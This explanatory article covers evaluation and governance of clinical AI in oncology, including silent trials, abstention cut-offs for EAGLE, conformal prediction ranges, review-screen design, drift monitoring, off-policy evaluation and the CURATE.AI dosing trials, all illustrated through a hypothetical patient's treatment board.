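A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with a prediction, because they never see it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported measures of accuracy, and relatively few discussed how people would work with the software. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, an international group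 called Project CANAIRI is now developing guidance. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

### The first live use

Some failures appear only when clinicians start to use the predictions. Clinicians may misread a score, receive it too late, or stop checking what it leaves out. Hospitals can look for these problems in a small live study before wider use. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that 151 experts helped to write, lists what reports of such studies should include. It has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, such as the study's objectives and funding.

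Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce the full checklist. The items most relevant to a tumour board ask researchers to report:

- how they trained the users, and how users' performance changed with practice;
- how the software handled missing or poor-quality data;
- how often users agreed with the software, why they departed from its advice, and when it changed their minds;
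- what errors occurred, what caused them, and whether anyone could correct them;
- any change to the software during the study.

Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, against the guideline. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones. Many of the studies came out before the guideline appeared in 2022 or soon after. Some also seem to have compared algorithms without any clinician using them, so they could not report whether clinicians agreed with or overrode the AI. The low AI-specific figure is therefore stronger evidence that this information was rarely available than that researchers ignored the guideline.

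DECIDE-AI does not set a pass mark. A study could report every item on the checklist and still find that clinicians followed most of the wrong advice. The hospital would have to decide how often clinicians could acceptably follow wrong advice, preferably before seeing the results.

### Input checks and unfamiliar cases

Once the model is in use, the software should check each case before making a prediction, because many models will return a number for any file in the right format. For Mrs Dunne, it should confirm that the laboratory used the expected sequencing panel, measured gene activity by the expected method and had a sample with enough tumour cells. Li and Liu (2026) warn in *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* that differences in equipment, reagents and sample preparation can lead a model to learn technical signatures instead of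 the disease. If most of the responders in the training data came from one laboratory, the model may predict response partly by recognising that laboratory's samples.

EAGLE also made errors on poor samples. Campanella and colleagues found that it gave low scores to some tumours with EGFR mutations when the sample was mostly blood or consisted of loose cells without tissue structure. On a public dataset, excluding slides with the most severe defects raised its performance score from 0.86 to 0.92. An input check can reject such samples, but only for faults the developer anticipated.

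Software can also flag cases unlike those in the training data. One method measures how far a new tumour's features are from those of the most similar training cases. If that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training cases, the software flags the tumour as unfamiliar.

This method detects differences only in the features it measures. Mrs Dunne's model does not take her number of past treatments as an input, so the software could classify her tumour as familiar even if every training patient had been treated only once. A written rule about which patients the model is for would catch this. Some misleading cases may also look entirely familiar. EAGLE gave a high score to a lung tumour that had no EGFR mutation but had one in ERBB2, a closely related gene.

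### Abstention

Abstention means that the model gives no prediction when a case is too uncertain or too unfamiliar. Campanella and colleagues designed a version of it for EAGLE. At their hospital, patients with this type of lung cancer usually have a rapid EGFR test followed by full sequencing. Under their rule, EAGLE's score replaces the rapid test only when it is very low or very high:

| EAGLE score | What the laboratory does |
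|---|---|
| Below 0.038 | Treats the tumour as negative and skips the rapid test |
| 0.038 to 0.995 | Does the rapid test |
| Above 0.995 | Treats the tumour as positive and skips the rapid test |

In the silent trial, this rule would have avoided 43% of the rapid tests. Its negative results were correct 96.3% of the time and its positive results 98.4% of the time, compared with 95.4% and 98.8% historically for the rapid test alone. Stricter cut-offs of 0.004 and 0.999 would have made slightly fewer errors but avoided only 18% of the tests. Patients would still need sequencing before treatment, because EAGLE doesn't distinguish between mutations that are treated with different drugs.

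A hospital may have to reset the cut-offs for its own patients. Rakaee and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.03 and 0.95 in Boston, which could have avoided up to 57% of the rapid tests. But the procedure's sensitivity was 84%, so it would have missed about one in six patients with a mutation until sequencing found the mutation.

Abstention works well for EAGLE because a good test is available when the model gives no answer. No test could settle which of Mrs Dunne's three drugs would work best, so if her model abstained, the board would have to choose without a prediction. That is better than relying on a misleading score. But a developer may be reluctant to sell a product that often gives no answer, and abstentions may be most common for patients with unusual cancers, for whom there is the least other evidence.

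### What a 90% interval guarantees

A model can also give a range instead of a single figure. Split conformal prediction is a method for producing ranges that contain the true result a chosen share of the time, even if the model itself is poor. Suppose a model predicts the percentage change in a tumour's size, and its developer wants ranges that are right 90% of the time:

1. Train the model, then set aside 99 further patients whose results are known and who played no part in the training. These are the calibration cases.
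2. Predict the result for each of the 99 and record the size of the error, ignoring its direction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 35 percentage points.
4. For a new patient, add and subtract 35 points. If the model predicts that the tumour will shrink by 20%, the range runs from 55% shrinkage to 15% growth.

With n calibration cases and a desired coverage of c, the developer uses the error in position (n + 1) × c, rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

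The guarantee follows from ranking the errors. If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, where it is no larger than the 90th calibration error, so the range contains her true result. An inaccurate model produces wider ranges, but the guarantee still holds.

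The argument fails if the calibration cases are cell lines and the new case is a patient. Suppose the model predicts how strongly a drug affects cells, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 99 cell lines, the 90th smallest error is 0.12 and the 60th is 0.06. If errors on patients' tumour cells are twice as large throughout, an error of 0.06 becomes 0.12, so a range of plus or minus 0.12 covers only about 60% of patients, although the software still labels it a 90% range. The new patient's error tends to be among the largest, so it is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order.

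Calibrating on patients fixes this only if they resemble the new patient. The 90% coverage is an average over all patients. Suppose four-fifths of patients have had one treatment and the rest have had two. If the ranges are right for 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, overall coverage is still 90%. The developer can calibrate each group separately, but this needs more data. With fewer than nine cases in a group, the method can't give a finite 90% range.

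For a yes-or-no outcome, such as four months without progression, the method lists the outcomes it can't rule out. With an estimate of 48%, the list would almost certainly include both "controlled" and "not controlled". The estimate could still be accurate, but seeing both outcomes would remind Mrs Dunne's board how uncertain the prediction is for her in particular.

### The review screen

The screen that displays a prediction can help board members judge the drugs separately from the score. It would grade the evidence for each drug in a separate column and list facts the model does not use.

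| Option | Model's estimate | Evidence for the treatment | Evidence for choosing by the score | Facts the model does not use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruquintinib | 48% | Randomised trial against placebo | None | Blood pressure rose on bevacizumab |
| Trifluridine/tipiracil with bevacizumab | 41% | Randomised trial against trifluridine/tipiracil alone | None | White cells fell dangerously low; blood pressure rose; she prefers to avoid infusions |
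| Regorafenib | 30% | Randomised trial against placebo | None | Blood pressure rose on bevacizumab |

The last column probably deserves more space than a list of influential genes, since explanations have done little to help doctors catch errors. The screen could link to the development and validation details that the FDA asks developers to disclose. The design could still fail if a hurried board reads only the percentages. No published experiment appears to have tested such a screen with drug-response predictions.

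The hospital can also hide the score until the board has recorded its own choice. Otherwise the score may shape members' opinions from the start, and nobody can later tell whether the model changed anything. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes a study of treatment after surgery for stage II colon cancer in which software disagreed with the board in about 30% of cases. After seeing the software's advice, the board changed its recommendation in about half of those cases, or 15% of the total. The board's first choices made it possible to measure the software's influence, but the rate of change doesn't show whether the new recommendations were better.

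Recording a choice before seeing the software's ranking takes time, and board members who have committed to a weak choice in writing may defend it even when the software ranks a better drug higher. A board that expects to see the ranking in two minutes may also enter the first drug that comes to mind. Hospitals could check for such hasty choices by comparing the board's first choices with those it made before it had the software.

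Hospitals should ask doctors for a reason both when they follow the model's advice and when they reject it, so that following is not the easier choice. A short list of reasons might include "we had already chosen this drug", "the score decided between equal options" and "the patient's history rules this out". The reasons would also separate two groups Niraula and colleagues describe, clinicians who disregard AI completely and those who examine each recommendation before keeping their own plan. Busy doctors may click the same reason every time, so someone has to read the entries occasionally.

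A second opinion is worth the extra time when the model and a guideline disagree. For example, ranking cetuximab first for Mrs Dunne would conflict with strong evidence that her KRAS mutation makes the drug ineffective. A molecular pathologist or another board could then review the case, ideally without seeing the ranking. This rule catches only errors that contradict a guideline. Guidelines accept all three of Mrs Dunne's actual options, so a wrong ranking among them would not trigger a review. The guideline may also be out of date, and a second board may disagree with the first for reasons unrelated to the software.

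### Logging outcomes and withdrawing a model

After treatment, the hospital needs a log that links each prediction to what happened. For Mrs Dunne, it should contain the model version, the input data, all three estimates, the board's first and final choices with its reasons, the drug and dose she took, and whether her cancer was under control at four months. Without the estimates for the two drugs she didn't take, reviewers can't tell which drugs the model rated lower.

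The log lets the hospital watch for drift, a decline in the model's performance as patients, treatments or laboratory methods change. The hospital should decide in advance what result would lead it to suspend the model, because people tend to find excuses for a system they already use. Suppose the hospital reviews the first 100 patients who took a drug the model gave a 48% chance of success. The table compares two possible rules for suspending the model.

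| Suspend the model if the number of successes is | Chance of suspending an accurate model | Chance of suspending it if the true rate is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 37 or fewer | 2% | 70% |
| 40 or fewer | 7% | 88% |

The second rule catches more bad models but also stops more good ones. It still seems better, because a false alarm does little harm when the board can manage without the ranking. A hospital with 25 such patients a year would need four years to apply either rule, but hospitals that use the same model could pool their logs. They could also watch for earlier warning signs, such as a sudden rise in unfamiliar cases or in the average prediction.

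An overall count can hide a problem in one group, as EAGLE's results in Asian patients show. Hospitals should therefore compare predictions with outcomes by ancestry, sex, age, sample type and number of earlier treatments. Checks on small groups will raise some false alarms and miss some real faults, so a poor result is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

Few hospitals can copy a tested routine for managing models once they are in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many papers saying that hospitals need a named owner for each model, a way to report problems and a plan for retiring it, but little direct evidence of how organisations actually monitor, change or retire models.

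### Outcomes for the drugs nobody took

Even a complete log can't show how Mrs Dunne would have done on regorafenib, and comparing her with patients who took it can mislead. In the invented example below, the two drugs work equally well, but doctors usually give fruquintinib to fitter patients and regorafenib to frailer ones.

| Cancer controlled at four months | Fruquintinib | Regorafenib |
|---|---|---|
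| Fitter patients | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Frailer patients | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All patients | 44 of 100 (44%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

In the bottom row, fruquintinib looks far better, so a model that always ranked it first would seem to give good advice. The bias also affects calibration, because a model that gave every patient a 44% chance on fruquintinib would match the log exactly, although the true figure for all 200 patients is 35%.

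*AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different way of choosing treatment. One method gives more weight to patients who received a drug that people like them rarely get. Each fitter patient had an 80% chance of receiving fruquintinib and each frailer patient a 20% chance, so the estimated number of successes if all 200 had taken it is:

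40 / 0.8 + 4 / 0.2 = 70, or 35%

The same calculation for regorafenib also gives 35%, which correctly shows no difference.

The correction works only if the log records everything that affected both the choice of drug and the outcome. If the oncologist judged frailty by watching a patient walk into the room and wrote nothing down, the correction can't account for it. It also needs some patients of each kind to have taken each drug. If a board always follows the ranking, that variation disappears, and no one can tell from its log whether the ranking was right. If the developer then retrains the model on the log, even under a change control plan that the FDA has accepted, the new version may repeat the old mistake with more confidence. Where the options are equal, assigning some patients at random, with their consent, would solve the problem.

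### CURATE.AI and the dosing trials

CURATE.AI, from the National University of Singapore, is one of the few systems whose advice doctors have followed in treating cancer patients while researchers recorded each decision. It proposes doses of a drug the oncologist has already chosen. *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)* (Tan, Teo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the plan for a trial in patients with metastatic tumours who were taking capecitabine, a chemotherapy tablet, alone or with another drug. Most of the trial's ten patients had colorectal cancer, according to the National University of Singapore (2022).

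The software uses only the patient's own data, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar cases. During each three-week cycle, the researchers pair the capecitabine dose with the blood level of a tumour marker, a substance that tends to rise and fall with the cancer. After at least three cycles at different doses, the software fits a curve:

response = a + b × dose + c × dose²

It then proposes the dose at which the curve predicts the best response. *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer* notes that this is not a conventional AI model, although the idea of using such a curve came from earlier work with neural networks.

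A curve of this kind always fits three points exactly, so the fit can't distinguish a real pattern from measurement error. Suppose a patient's marker falls by 10% at 60% of the standard dose, by 20% at 80%, and by 18% at the full dose. The curve puts the best dose at about 87%. If the last reading had been 24%, the best permitted dose would have been the full dose. The next cycle is the first real test of the curve.

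Tan and colleagues let their software propose only 50 to 100% of the standard dose, and the doctor could narrow this range for each patient. If no suitable dose fell within the range, the software made no proposal and the doctor decided as usual. After a severe side effect that did not involve the blood, the software had to propose a lower dose next. The doctor approved every dose and could choose one that the software had not proposed.

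*PRECISE CURATE.AI* (Blasiak, Truong and colleagues, 2022) reported interim results in which doctors considered the software's proposed dose in 27 of 40 dosing decisions and accepted it in 26. They did not consider a proposal in the other 13 decisions, for reasons that included too little time before the first dose and complicated medical circumstances. NUS Medicine's *Right patient, right dose, right time* (2025) gives a final acceptance rate of 97.2%, which excludes decisions in which the doctors did not consider a proposal. Across all 40 interim decisions, the doctors used the software's dose in 65%.

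The protocol treated an acceptance rate above 70% as a sign that a larger trial was feasible. That is reasonable for feasibility, but high acceptance can also mean that doctors have stopped checking. A more reassuring explanation here is that the doctors did much of their review before deciding whether to accept a dose. They excluded doses they considered unsafe by setting the permitted range before the software proposed one, and they also decided when the software was not relevant.

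The average prescribed dose was 20% below the projected standard dose. The trial's design made some reduction likely, because the software could not propose more than the standard dose and needed results at several doses. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the lower doses controlled cancer as well or caused fewer side effects.

In *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient*, Blasiak, Tan and colleagues (2024) followed an 80-year-old man with a rare blood cancer for two years while CURATE.AI proposed his ibrutinib doses. His doctors considered CURATE.AI relevant in 23 of 26 treatment cycles and accepted its proposal in 22. They set it aside when he caught COVID-19, and the researchers left the affected cycles out of his dose-response curve so that the infection would not distort it.

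The doctors overrode the software once, in cycle 25. The software had made its proposal a cycle earlier, and the doctors had since raised the highest dose they thought the patient could tolerate. They had good reason to override it because they were using newer information.

From cycle 14 onwards, the software's proposals mostly matched the standard dose adjusted for what the patient could tolerate, so accepting them changed little. Over the two years, the total dose it recommended differed from the projected standard dose by 22.3%, but from the adjusted standard by only 11.6%. The second comparison is fairer because doctors adjust doses for side effects without software. His anaemia improved and his disease was stable, but nobody can tell from one patient how he would have done with ordinary dosing.

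Three of the researchers who wrote the 2021 protocol have a financial interest in the results. They hold or have applied for patents on AI-based drug development and personalised medicine, and two own shares in a company that has licensed related technology. NUS Medicine says that larger randomised trials are to follow. These should compare CURATE.AI with doctors who adjust doses in the usual way, because doctors already reduce doses and a comparison with the full standard dose would overstate the software's effect.
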